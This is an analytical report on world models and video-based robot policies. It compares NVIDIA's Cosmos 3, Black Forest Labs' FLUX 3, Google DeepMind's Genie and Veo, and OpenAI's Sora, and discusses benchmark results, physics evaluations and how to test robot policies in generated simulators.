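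The reasoner helps less with controlling a robot than its name suggests. In the action modes, its standard input is only the instruction, so it doesn't reason about the camera images as the robot moves. NVIDIA's robot policy succeeded on 36.8% of RoboLab-120 trials with the default instructions but only 20.6% with the vague ones. The success rate of FLUX 3 Action, which has no such reasoner, fell proportionally less.

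### Three ways to use an action

During training, NVIDIA varies which tokens are clean and which are noisy. This teaches one network three tasks:

| Mode | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Forward dynamics | A picture of the cup and a specific push | Video of what follows |
| Inverse dynamics | A video of the cup sliding | The movement behind it |
| Policy | A picture of the cup and an instruction | Movements, with video of what follows |

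Cosmos 3 is a world model in the strict sense because it can do forward dynamics, which means predicting the result of a given action. Its policy mode also makes it a WAM, like FLUX 3 Action. BFL has published no test of FLUX 3 doing forward dynamics.

Cosmos 3 describes movements in a shared format. For a gripper, three numbers give the change in position, six give the rotation, and one gives how far the gripper is open. Each kind of robot or vehicle has its own small input and output layers, and all of them share the rest of the network.

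Inverse dynamics can add missing action labels to ordinary video. After further training on NVIDIA's driving data, Nano reconstructed a car's path from six-second clips with an average error of 0.98 metres. Depth Anything 3, a general model without that specialised training, was off by 9.29 metres.

In a simple pushing simulation, NVIDIA compared an Edge model trained on all three tasks with separate models for each. The joint model was better at inferring and choosing movements but slightly worse at predicting the video. Each task got the same number of training steps either way, so the joint model had three times as much training as each separate model, which may explain part of its advantage.

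### Training data and licence

NVIDIA pretrained the generator on 767 million images and 348 million video clips, 139 million of which had usable sound. This stage used no action data. Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) reports a training total of 20 trillion tokens, which matches the figure for Super. The smaller Nano processed about 33 trillion.

A second stage, which NVIDIA calls mid-training, added 61,300 hours of video with matching action records. About two thirds came from people wearing head-mounted cameras and included measurements of their hand positions. Driving made up 16%, robots 9%, and camera movements the rest. The robot recordings include failed attempts, which matter for a simulator because a model trained only on successful pushes has little basis for predicting that a cup will topple.

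NVIDIA also ran a test similar to the one BFL's argument for joint training lacks. It trained two copies of Nano from the same checkpoint, one on video alone and the other on the same video with sound. The copy trained with sound scored 79.1 on text-to-video, compared with 78.6 for the other, and 82.2 on image-to-video, compared with 81.7. Adding sound evidently did no harm, but with only one run of each, a half-point gain is weak evidence that it helps.

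The licence, the Linux Foundation's OpenMDW-1.1, allows commercial use, so a factory can adapt Cosmos 3 and use it in production without a separate agreement, which BFL requires for FLUX 3 Action. Besides the weights, NVIDIA released code, synthetic datasets and an evaluation benchmark. Outsiders can't repeat the training, because the release doesn't include the general video collection and the recordings of people's hands are proprietary.

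### Predicting the result of a chosen movement

NVIDIA tested forward dynamics on DROID, a collection of recordings from real robot arms. After further training on DROID, the model received a starting frame and 16 recorded movements, and predicted the next 16 frames. NVIDIA then compared the predicted frames with the camera recordings.

The measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. With pixel values between 0 and 1, it is:

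PSNR = −10 × log₁₀(mean squared error)

Higher scores are better, and three extra decibels mean half the squared error. Super scored 26.0 and Nano 25.5, compared with 23.0 for Ctrl-World, a specialised robot simulator. Without mid-training on actions, Super scored 22.7 and Nano 23.2, so the larger model did better only after that training.

These results test a world model against reality, but PSNR weights every pixel equally, and most pixels show a table or wall that hardly changes. Suppose a predicted frame is perfect except that a cup covering 1% of the picture is in the wrong place. About 2% of the pixels are then wrong, counting both where the cup appears and where it should be. If each is off by a third of the brightness range, the squared error across the frame averages 0.02 × 0.11 = 0.0022, which gives 26.5 decibels. That is better than Super's average, even though the frame misplaces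 the object a robot developer cares about.

The predictions also covered only 16 frames and one recorded set of movements for each starting frame. A harder test would be to predict the results of two different pushes from the same starting frame and compare each prediction with the real outcome.

NVIDIA's robot policy predicts video along with its movements. As a further check, researchers ran those movements in the RoboLab simulator and compared the resulting video with the predicted one. The two matched more closely from a camera beside the table (a PSNR of 23.2 decibels) than from the camera on the wrist (17.3). The wrist camera moves with the arm, so the model has to predict things that weren't visible in the starting image.

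### Making training data

Robot developers can also use Cosmos 3 to generate training data. If they supply the movements and the model generates the video, each clip comes with its action labels. NVIDIA reports that the company Agile Robots uses Cosmos 3 this way to produce varied training examples for its policies.

Another method starts from a conventional simulator, which records exactly where everything is but may produce unrealistic pictures. A developer gives Cosmos 3 a depth map, outlines, or a map of the road and traffic, and the model generates realistic video with the same layout. BFL advertises that FLUX 3 Video accepts text, still pictures and clips, which give much less precise control.

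Cosmos 3 has these capabilities, but NVIDIA's report doesn't measure whether a robot learns better from the generated data. It does test synthetic data for training Cosmos 3 itself. Adding scenes from five sets of simulator data raised Nano's overall video score from 79.67 to 79.77. Scores for scenes with people fell with every set, including the one made to show people. That data came from conventional simulators, so the result is weak evidence about video from Cosmos 3, but it is a reason to test generated data before relying on it.

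### From 28.1% to 36.8%

NVIDIA's most useful experiment for judging FLUX 3 compares two robot policies. Both use Nano's architecture, and NVIDIA trained them on the same DROID demonstrations with the same recipe and amount of compute. One started from the checkpoint NVIDIA pretrained on images, video and sound, and the other from the full Cosmos 3 checkpoint, which had also been through mid-training. The table gives their success rates on RoboLab-120, with π0.5 for comparison.

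| Instructions and tasks | Pretrained checkpoint | Full checkpoint | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, all tasks | 28.1% | 36.8% | 28.0% |
| Default, simple tasks | 30.3% | 40.6% | 29.7% |
| Default, moderate tasks | 28.7% | 35.4% | 31.5% |
| Default, complex tasks | 18.2% | 25.3% | 13.5% |
| Vague, all tasks | 16.7% | 20.6% | 15.2% |
| Specific, all tasks | 30.2% | 39.7% | 28.1% |

With the default instructions, the policy that started from the full checkpoint succeeded in about 442 of 1,200 trials, and the one that started from the pretrained checkpoint succeeded in about 337. The gap is too large to be due to chance in the trials, but NVIDIA reports only one policy from each starting point.

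Both policies have the same architecture, but they differ in what the network had learned before training on DROID. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs*, an article for developers, is therefore wrong to take the result as evidence that "the improvement comes from the architecture, not just from scale".

The comparison measures what mid-training adds, not the value of training on images, video and sound together, since both policies had that training. In *Cosmos 3*, NVIDIA attributes the gain to action data from many sources, which is the most likely explanation. But mid-training also added selected robot and driving videos, simulated scenes and 2.4 trillion tokens of further training. It included DROID recordings too, so the full checkpoint had already been trained on DROID data before the final stage. The equal compute applies only to that final stage.

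A second experiment makes it less likely that the head start explains the whole gain. NVIDIA adapted both checkpoints to LIBERO's simulated tasks, which it describes as new to the model. After 500 training steps, the full checkpoint succeeded 24.6% of the time and the pretrained one 0%. After 1,000 steps, the rates were 91.4% and 73.8%. By 2,000 they were 97.4% and 95.2%, close enough that the difference could be chance, so mid-training mainly made learning faster on these easier tasks.

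The policy that scored 28.1% did as well as π0.5, which had learned from far more recordings of robot movements. Before DROID, the policy's generator had trained on images, video and sound but no actions. This supports the idea that video can replace some robot demonstrations, although the reasoner's training had included robot tasks. Nano also has almost five times as many parameters as π0.5, and it pulled ahead only after mid-training.

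BFL's results follow the same pattern, since its model reached only 11.6% when trained on DROID directly after general pretraining. Learning from video gives both companies' models a good start, but much of the policies' ability seems to come from later training that includes actions.

Some of those actions can come from people. NVIDIA trained one model on recordings of people's hands before adapting it to a robot made by AgiBot, and adapted a second model to the robot without that step. The first model predicted the robot's video better throughout, and its squared error was eventually more than a quarter lower. However, it also had more training in total, and the test covered prediction, not control. Still, the result somewhat supports BFL's decision to add footage of people handling objects to FLUX 3's training.

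### Free models and paid chips

NVIDIA can afford to give Cosmos 3 away because it sells the hardware customers need to run it. Nano's robot policy runs on one or two RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards beside the robot, and Edge runs on Jetson Thor inside it. NVIDIA's simulators made the synthetic training scenes. Axios also says hardware makers benefit from the open release.

NVIDIA can still earn money from its hardware when a robot maker chooses a rival's model over Cosmos 3 or later switches to one such as FLUX. Mimic runs FLUX-mimic on an NVIDIA graphics card, and BFL measures the speed of FLUX 3 Action on NVIDIA chips.

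Unlike NVIDIA, BFL has no chip business, so it needs companies to pay for its models. It lets researchers use FLUX 3 Action for free in the hope that manufacturers will buy a licence, but manufacturers can already use Cosmos 3 commercially for free. BFL's best argument is efficiency, because FLUX 3 Action is faster than Nano, has fewer than half as many parameters and succeeds more often. A manufacturer whose robot only has room for a small computer has a reason to pay, since NVIDIA's smaller alternative, the Edge policy, reached only 22.9% on RoboLab-120, according to the table BFL published with its model.

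NVIDIA also competes with BFL in still images. In late May, a version of Super specialised for images ranked first among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's text-to-image list and fourth overall, with the help of software that rewrote the prompts. In NVIDIA's own tests, it followed prompts better than FLUX.2 [dev], scoring 91.4 against 87.6, but was worse at Chinese lettering.

NVIDIA also hosts the leaderboard on which its robot policies compete with BFL's. Its researchers helped choose the tasks, the tests run in its simulator, and it decides how companies submit results. This could favour its own models, because their developers may know better than outsiders what scores well on the benchmark. There is no obvious sign of this in the rankings, where FLUX 3 Action and several other systems are above Cosmos 3. Yang and colleagues have also published the benchmark's code, so other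 laboratories can run the tests themselves, as Apple did.

NVIDIA says the rankings correlate strongly with those of RoboArena, where people compare two policies on real DROID robots without knowing which is which. The Cosmos 3 policy led RoboArena on 30 May with 1,870 points, but that score came from only 20 comparisons and had a standard deviation of 122. Spirit v1.6 was second with 1,785 points from 157 comparisons, so the order of the two was still uncertain.

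## Google DeepMind and OpenAI: video generators as simulators

Unlike NVIDIA, which built Cosmos 3 for robots from the start, OpenAI and Google DeepMind began with video generators, as Black Forest Labs (BFL) did, and argued that these would become simulators of the physical world. OpenAI made that argument about its own video generator in February 2024, more than two years before FLUX 3, and has since shut that product down. Google DeepMind now offers a live simulator to paying customers and has tested robot policies inside a video model.

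### What became of Sora

OpenAI's *Sora* (2024) introduced a model that could make videos from text and extend existing ones. The company called it a foundation for models that can understand and simulate the real world. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is much more than a text to video generator*, OpenAI saw larger video models as "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". It also listed Sora's faults: glass didn't break properly, food sometimes looked the same after someone had eaten from it, and objects could appear from nowhere. OpenAI thought further scaling could fix them.

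This was a claim about world models in the looser sense, since users could describe an action to Sora only in words.

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora used a great deal of computing power, which all the leading AI companies were short of. OpenAI scheduled the app to close on 26 April and the API on 24 September, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

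The research team stayed, and an OpenAI spokesperson said it would continue "to focus on world simulation research to advance robotics", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). OpenAI also told the BBC that the technology behind realistic video could help train robots, according to City AM's *OpenAI shuts Sora and drops Disney deal in AI reset*. Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Redirects Sora's Video Tech Toward World-Simulation for Robotics* reports that the team's lead described the new aim as simulating arbitrary environments at high fidelity. The statements included no model, release date or robot result, so they can't be compared with the measurements from Runway and NVIDIA.

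### How Genie learned to respond to controls

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate worlds that users can move through. Training one requires knowing which control produced each change on screen, but ordinary video doesn't record that. In *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*, a Genie researcher explains that the first version solved this with latent actions, which the model learned from unlabelled video.

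The method needs two networks. One compresses the change between successive frames into a very small code. The other predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. The code is too small to hold a picture, so training pushes the first network to encode only what can't be predicted from the earlier frames, such as whether a character jumped or ran left. If there are eight possible codes, the third might come to mean "jump" in every game. When someone plays, their button press supplies the code, so the first network is no longer needed.

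The researchers trained one such model on platform games and another on robot recordings, and found that the codes had recognisable meanings. But a small set of codes allows only coarse control. One code might mean "move the gripper left" without distinguishing two centimetres from three, a difference that could determine whether a cup slides or falls.

### How long the worlds last

Later versions added three dimensions, real-time response and sound:

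| Version | Introduced | What it generates | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 1 | March 2024 | Two-dimensional worlds | None |
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | Three-dimensional worlds at 360p, not in real time | None |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | Worlds at 720p, in real time | US subscribers to Google AI Ultra, from 29 January 2026 |
| Genie 4 | 27 October 2026 | Real-time worlds with sound and speech | Eligible AI Ultra subscribers, from 18 November 2026 |

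Wikiwand's *Genie (world model)* gives the dates for the first three. The dates for Genie 4 come from *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) and *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026). Google also offers the newest model to developers through the Gemini API and AI Studio.

Reports on how long these worlds stay consistent often mix up two measures, memory and session length. Memory determines whether a cup is still on the table when the user turns back to it. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) put Genie 2's memory at about ten seconds. Genie 3 generates each frame from the earlier ones, going back up to a minute, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. Session length is how long the simulation runs before it visibly breaks down. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically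 alter the state* reported that Genie 2 could run for up to a minute in theory, but often much less in practice, and that Genie 3 can run for several minutes.

The reported time limits for Genie 4 conflict. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reported that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, lists a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction. The lower figure is probably closer to what subscribers get, because it comes from the company's own list of limitations. On either figure, Google isn't ahead of Runway, whose GWM Worlds 2 has no preset limit.

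Users can type changes while the world runs, such as new weather or another character. Google DeepMind says that objects can change or drift as a session continues, and that interactions between several independent characters are still hard to model.

### Agents inside generated worlds

Besides entertainment, Google DeepMind (2024) intended Genie 2 for training and testing agents in an unlimited variety of new worlds, because a lack of varied environments had held such training back. The company also tested SIMA, its general-purpose agent for virtual worlds, in worlds generated by Genie 3. The researchers gave SIMA a goal, SIMA chose actions, and Genie 3 generated what followed.

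TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* notes that Genie 3 received SIMA's actions but not its goal. The test would be of little use if the simulator also received the goal, because given the instruction "put the cup on the tray", it might generate a cup arriving on the tray whatever the agent did.

Google DeepMind's first robotics demonstration with Genie 4 lacks this separation. A Gemini model writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it generates the scene. Genie therefore generates the robot's movements along with everything else in the video. Such a video may help someone picture a plan, but it can't show whether a real robot's motor commands would carry it out.

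In February 2026, the driverless-car company Waymo, a sister company of Google, adapted Genie 3 into a driving simulator called the Waymo World Model.

### Genie, Veo and Gemini Omni

Google has two other lines of video models. Veo makes cinematic clips with sound, and Gemini Omni creates media from many kinds of input. Omni's Flash version nearly tied with FLUX 3 in BFL's preference test.

The three lines increasingly share technology. Genie 3 used techniques from Veo 3, and Genie 4 builds on Gemini Omni, which Google says "anchors" the simulation in how real things look and behave. Genie 4 may have started from Omni's weights, or it may only borrow Omni's methods. Gangwar reports that for complicated requests, Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks the goal into smaller steps, checks the scene as Genie generates it, and revises the steps if the user intervenes.

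However, Google hasn't merged the products. Its website still lists Veo, Genie and Gemini Robotics as separate specialised models. BFL aims for one network that handles video and action together, while Google links a fast simulator to a separate planning model.

Google's *Project Genie* defines "world model" in close to the strict sense, covering how an environment changes and how actions affect it. Genie 4 meets this definition for camera movements and, more loosely, for typed events.

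### What Veo 3 could do without extra training

If video generators learn how the world works, they should be able to solve visual problems that nobody trained them for. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, tested this at Google DeepMind. They gave Veo 3 a starting picture and a written request, and judged whether the eight-second clip solved the task. They tried 62 tasks twelve times each. These are some of the physical ones, with the published success rates converted to counts:

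| Request | Correct clips out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Pick up a vase and lay it on its side | 12 |
| Have two robot hands open a jar | 12 |
| Let go of a rock, which should sink | 10 |
| Drape a silk scarf over a vase | 8 |
| Let go of a bottle cap, which should float | 7 |
| Let objects fall on Earth | 6 |
| Let objects fall on the Moon | 6 |
| Have robot hands pick up a hammer | 6 |
| Rotate two metal balls in one palm | 1 |

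Twelve attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still get all twelve right in about one in twenty such tests. The researchers also scored the clips themselves by eye, and no robot tried any of the movements.

The difference between a plausible result and a correct one was especially clear when Veo 3 had to show a person getting a walnut out of an aquarium. The person retrieved it with a tool in 11 clips, but in 10 of those something passed through the glass.

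The team measured performance more systematically on seven other tasks. Veo 3 solved 78% of mazes on a five-by-five grid, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had released only months earlier. A maze counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. If every maze were equally hard, 78% in ten attempts would correspond to about 14% per attempt, though the average could be higher because some mazes are easier than others. A robot could generate ten plans before moving, but it would need a way to identify one that works.

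Allowing repeated attempts inflates a second result. When prompted to line up all the animals in a picture of one to nine animals, Veo 3 got the number right within ten attempts in up to 93% of cases. Random guessing would succeed in 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 69% of cases, which is about how well Veo 2 did.

Google's system rewrites each request with a language model before Veo receives it, so the language model may be producing some of the solutions. Wiedemer and colleagues suspect it solved the Sudoku puzzles. For mazes, robot navigation and symmetry, they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably work out the answer from the picture alone.

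Veo 3's failures matter more for simulation. A falling glass landed without breaking and then righted itself, and two colliding objects paused on impact. When the researchers drew arrows on balls to show which way each should move, Veo 3 couldn't follow them consistently. This is close to the test of a strict world model, since each arrow specifies an action. Wiedemer and colleagues argue that better prompts might reveal more ability, and Google says Genie 4 now simulates collisions. In 2025, though, Veo 3 could often generate a likely event but couldn't reliably generate the one that a specified push would cause.

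### Testing robots inside Veo

Further training can give a video model the control it lacks. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, trained Veo 2 further on a large set of robot recordings, so that it could predict video from a starting image and a sequence of robot poses. They then used it to test policies for ALOHA 2, a robot with two arms:

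1. The policy receives an instruction and pictures from four cameras, and outputs a second of movement.
2. Veo receives the resulting poses and generates the frames that should follow, with all four camera views side by side in one picture.
3. The policy receives those frames and chooses its next movements.
4. After eight seconds, a person decides whether the task succeeded.

The team tested eight versions of a vision-language-action model in the simulator on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and ran the same combinations on real robots. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, which makes it useful for choosing between them. Its success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were consistently lower, so it isn't useful for predicting them.

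Correlation doesn't directly measure whether the order is right, so the researchers also used the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, they find the others that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, and take the largest gap in real success rate. The score is the average of those gaps:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · wrong(i, j)

Here R is the real success rate, n is the number of policies, and wrong(i, j) is 1 if the simulator reverses the pair and 0 otherwise. For example, if three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 55% of the time and the simulator swaps only the last two, the score is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.03. If it reverses the whole order, the score is 0.23. Swapping two nearly equal policies therefore raises the score only slightly.

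In a harder test, the researchers used Google's image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object to the overhead picture. A second version of Veo generated the other three views. The researchers then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that toys would affect performance least, a new background more, and a new object to handle most. Across these changes, the MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. Runway reports a higher correlation of 0.95 for its own simulator, but the tests differ.

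The simulated videos also showed why a policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar banana. In a safety test, the simulated gripper touched a person's hand when the robot was told, "Quick, grab the red block!" The team reproduced that behaviour on a real robot with props. Even an imperfect simulator is useful for safety testing, because a false alarm requires only one careful check, while a missed hazard could injure someone.

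Contact with small objects remained a problem. In one video, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another, a fault OpenAI had admitted in Sora almost two years earlier. Such errors may explain why the simulated success rates were too low, since an object that changes during a grasp can make a good attempt fail.

Other work has addressed the slow generation and the human scoring. In *WorldGym*, Sherry Yang had already used a vision-language model to judge attempts simulated by a video model, and also found a high correlation with real success rates. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* combines a similar judge with a faster video model. This model generates each stretch of video in a few steps, and its training contexts are more like those that arise when it runs on its own output. Across eight policies and 4,188 simulated attempts, the results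 correlated at 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard. This is strong evidence that a video model can rank robot policies, although RoboArena supplies only relative scores.

### What a company of about 100 people can match

BFL has matched the largest laboratories at generating video clips, and OpenAI has left that market. The cost of running a popular video product was evidently a problem even for OpenAI, with all its resources. BFL has also built robot policies from its video backbone. It relies on other companies' reasoning models for planning, whereas Google can connect Genie to its own reasoning models.

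Simulation is the part BFL has not pursued. The company has released no live world and published no test of policies inside FLUX 3. Company size alone can't explain this, because Runway has done both. Google has advantages that are hard to copy, including a fleet of robots that recorded demonstrations for a year and a sister company that needs a driving simulator. But Google's robot tests ran on Veo 2, a video model more than a year older than FLUX 3.

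BFL and mimic may already have most of what they need for a first test. They have plenty of industrial recordings, and the BMW study's foam-cover test measured real success rates for 18 trained policies. If BFL trained FLUX 3 to predict video from robot movements, it could run the same 18 policies in simulation and compare their ranking with the one from the real trials, without new trials on a real robot.

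## Does learning to predict video teach a model how the world works?

Black Forest Labs (BFL), Runway and OpenAI have all justified the step from video to robots or simulators with roughly the same argument:

1. A video looks real only if its physics is right.
2. A model that makes realistic video has therefore learned physics.
3. A robot can use that knowledge to choose its movements.

Other researchers have tested each of these claims, mostly in 2026. None of their physics tests included FLUX 3, but two included close rivals.

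### Videos that look right and move wrong

In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video models on simulated balls that moved, fell and collided. The models were accurate for speeds and sizes like those in the training data but failed outside that range, and making the models larger didn't fix this. They had trained only on simple simulations, so the result is weak evidence about generators trained on huge amounts of real video. Tests have since found that such generators also make errors in everyday scenes. *PhyWorldBench* (2025), for example, reported that text-to-video models still had difficulty generating realistic motion.

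Physics is hard to measure in a generated clip, because nobody knows how large the scene is or how fast time runs in it. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, got round this by putting two objects in each scene. For example, two blocks of different mass that slide down identical ramps should reach the bottom together, whatever the scale. If F₁ and F₂ are two quantities that should be equal, such as the arrival times, the score is:

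S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

The researchers filmed real experiments on eight phenomena, gave six video generators the first frame and a description, and tracked the objects in the clips they produced. Two blocks that arrive after 20 and 30 frames score 0.8, and if one takes three times as long as the other, they score 0.5. For momentum and projectiles, the score is the share of scenes in which the object that should travel further does.

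| Generator | All eight phenomena | Sliding blocks | Free fall | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-14B (Alibaba) | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Gemini Omni (Google) | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Veo 3.1 (Google) | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Wan2.2-5B (Alibaba) | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Cosmos 2.5, 14B (NVIDIA) | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Cosmos 2.5, 2B (NVIDIA) | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

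Gemini Omni Flash nearly tied with FLUX 3 in BFL's preference test, so a model can be popular with viewers without a high physics score. Of the eight tests, the one closest to pushing a cup is the momentum test, in which a ball rolls down a ramp and knocks a block along. Guessing which block slides further would be right about half the time, so scores near zero probably mean that most clips had no usable collision. The researchers acknowledge that they don't automatically separate missing or deformed objects from physics errors.

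The paper concludes that larger networks aren't more consistent, but in both families the larger version scored higher overall, and Wan's score doubled. The larger versions scored lower on only some phenomena, including momentum in both families.

The test by Thozhiyoor and colleagues shows that a generator can produce very good-looking video and still get simple mechanics wrong. They also describe visual quality and physical accuracy as nearly unrelated, but all six generators scored about 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality. Those scores are too similar to tell whether better-looking models have better physics.

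Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, tested a wider range of models. Eight generators attempted 40 tasks, from bouncing balls to melting ice, with four clips per task. Software measured angles, times and distances in each clip and compared them with the relevant law. A clip could earn up to 15 points for coherence and 85 for physics, but an incoherent clip got no physics points. Animations that followed the laws exactly averaged 97.5 out of 100 for physics, which suggests the measurements work.

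ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 came first with 57.8 points, more than 40 short of a perfect score. MiniMax H3 followed with 54.9 and NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Super with 42.5. CogVideoX1.5-5B, a small open model, came last with 18.8. ByteDance and MiniMax also did well in Arena's viewer votes in September, so generators that make better-looking videos may also tend to simulate physics better.

Scores varied widely by task. All eight models scored above 93 on connected vessels, in which water should stand at the same level. In free fall, an object should drop four times as far in twice the time. Every free-fall clip passed the coherence check, but the average score was 26.6. Coherence supplied 12 to 15 of those points, and the rest, rescaled, give a physics score of roughly 14 to 17 out of 100. No model scored above 26.1 on a collision between equal masses. The generators evidently reproduce settled water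 much better than falling or struck objects, and a robot that pushes things around depends on predicting how such objects move.

Viewers are not a reliable check on whether a video obeys physics, so a video can win their votes without doing so. When annotators rated the physics of Gao's clips, two people put a pair of clips in the same order, or agreed on a tie, only 57% of the time. In *Physion-Eval* (Du, Zou and colleagues, 2026), experts looking for errors found at least one visible glitch in 83.3% of third-person clips and 93.5% of first-person clips from five leading models, in scenes chosen because physics matters in them. The first-person view is also the closest to what a robot's own cameras record.

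The benchmarks also have errors. Physics-IQ compares generated clips with recordings of 66 real experiments. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found possible measurement errors in more than half of its samples, such as a misleading prompt or unrelated movement in the recording. After they corrected these and changed the scoring, the ranking of six generators changed by the equivalent of about 4 of the 15 pairs swapping order. Small differences between models on such tests therefore mean little, though prompt wording is less likely to explain the very low scores on free fall.

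A training experiment gives more direct evidence that the physics in generated video can improve without the video looking more realistic. In *MiMaAlign*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained an older open generator, CogVideoX-2B, to match features from two other networks, one that had learned how motion continues and one that recognises events. Its score on a physics benchmark called VideoPhy rose from 26.2 to 31.7, while its general video quality held steady. Further training without those extra targets raised the score only to 26.5, so in this case the motion and event targets improved physics more than additional video training alone.

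This also complicates BFL's case for Self-Flow. Chefer and colleagues found that outside encoders such as V-JEPA 2 barely improved generated video or made it worse, but they measured how statistically similar the video was to real video, not how accurate its physics was.

### Why wrong physics may not stop a robot

A video model that fails these tests can still be useful for controlling robots. Wan2.2-5B scored only 0.21 in Principia, yet three research groups built robot policies on it in 2026, and one of those policies completed 80% of its real-world trials in unfamiliar settings.

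The groups trained the model further on robot video, which probably corrected some of its errors. Most of the tasks also involve slow movements with the object held in a gripper, so the laws of free fall and collision hardly matter. The robot checks its cameras repeatedly, so a policy mainly needs to predict where the gripper and the object will be in the next second or two.

Success on such tasks therefore shows that a video model's features are useful, which is what matters to a factory, but it is poor evidence that the model has learned physics in general.

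### Learning from video and generating it

Video could help a robot policy at three points: during pretraining, while the policy learns from robot demonstrations, and when the robot is running. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates the last two. Its model learns to predict video and movements together, but the part that outputs movements never has access to future frames. When the robot is running, the model processes only the current picture and generates no video.

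*iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same design in harder conditions, training it on DROID's varied robot recordings and evaluating it in environments absent from that data. The table combines the two studies. RoboTwin is a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots.

| Design | RoboTwin | LIBERO | New settings, simulated | New settings, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
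| Generates future video, then acts | 91.3% | 98.0% | 96.7% | 80.0% |
| Fast-WAM | 91.8% | 97.6% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Fast-WAM without the video loss | 83.8% | 93.5% | – | – |
| iWAM | – | – | 91.7% | 85.0% |

On RoboTwin and LIBERO, removing the video loss lowered performance far more than skipping video generation at run time. The same was true for folding real towels, where the version without the video loss succeeded only 10% of the time. Skipping generation also cut the computing delay from 810 to 190 milliseconds. Yuan and colleagues concluded that video prediction may help mainly during training. The BMW study's foam-cover test is consistent with this, as FLUX-mimic did much worse without its video loss.

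That conclusion holds less well in new settings. Fast-WAM computes its features from the current picture alone, which may be enough when the test resembles the training data. In unfamiliar places, it sometimes handled the wrong object or stopped after a missed grasp, while the version that first generated a prediction of what would happen next usually succeeded.

But the lack of video prediction can't fully explain the 9.2% success rate, because π0.5 doesn't predict video either and reached 65% on the same simulated tasks. π0.5 had much more robot data, which may have made up for the missing prediction.

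Kapoor and colleagues' iWAM keeps most of the benefit without generating the video. Suppose a gripper could approach a cup from the left or the right. In flow matching, the starting noise determines which future the model generates. iWAM's video network learns to convert noise into a finished future, or a future back into noise, in one step. During training, it converts the demonstrated future into its matching noise, then takes one step forward from that noise. The action network uses the features from that step, so they correspond to the movements it has to copy. When the robot runs, iWAM starts from random noise and needs only one pass, which makes it about six times faster than generating the video.

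FLUX-mimic is closer to iWAM than to Fast-WAM because its backbone also makes one pass over noise in place of the future frames. But it lacks iWAM's step for finding the matching noise. When Kapoor and colleagues tried a one-pass version with unmatched noise, it fitted the DROID data poorly, although it did about as well as iWAM on a variant of LIBERO. The BMW tests used familiar tasks, so they don't show whether FLUX-mimic would have trouble in new settings.

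### What should the model predict?

Several groups accept that robots should learn from video but object to using an ordinary video generator. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, argue that generic video training doesn't teach a model how actions change the world. From a clip of a sliding cup, the model can learn that cups slide without learning which push caused the motion.

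Their system, LingBot-VA 2.0, still learns from web video but first infers a latent action for each change between frames, much as the first Genie did. The main model then trains from scratch to predict these latent actions and the features of upcoming frames. It processes frames strictly in order, as a robot would receive them.

LingBot-VA 2.0 scored 93.6% on RoboTwin, compared with 92.2% for its predecessor, which adapted an existing video generator. That gain can't confirm the objection, because the new system also had a different architecture and thousands more hours of robot demonstrations. NVIDIA's comparison of two Cosmos 3 checkpoints is better evidence that training with actions helps, though it doesn't test latent actions. BFL has partly accepted the point in practice by training FLUX 3 Action on video with recorded actions before adapting it to a robot.

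Another objection is that video generators compress frames in a way that preserves colour and texture, but a robot picking up a cup needs information about how far away the handle is and which pixels belong to the cup. In *Flex-π*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a world action model to predict not only video but also a map of each pixel's position in 3D and features from DINOv3, an image encoder that is good at distinguishing objects.

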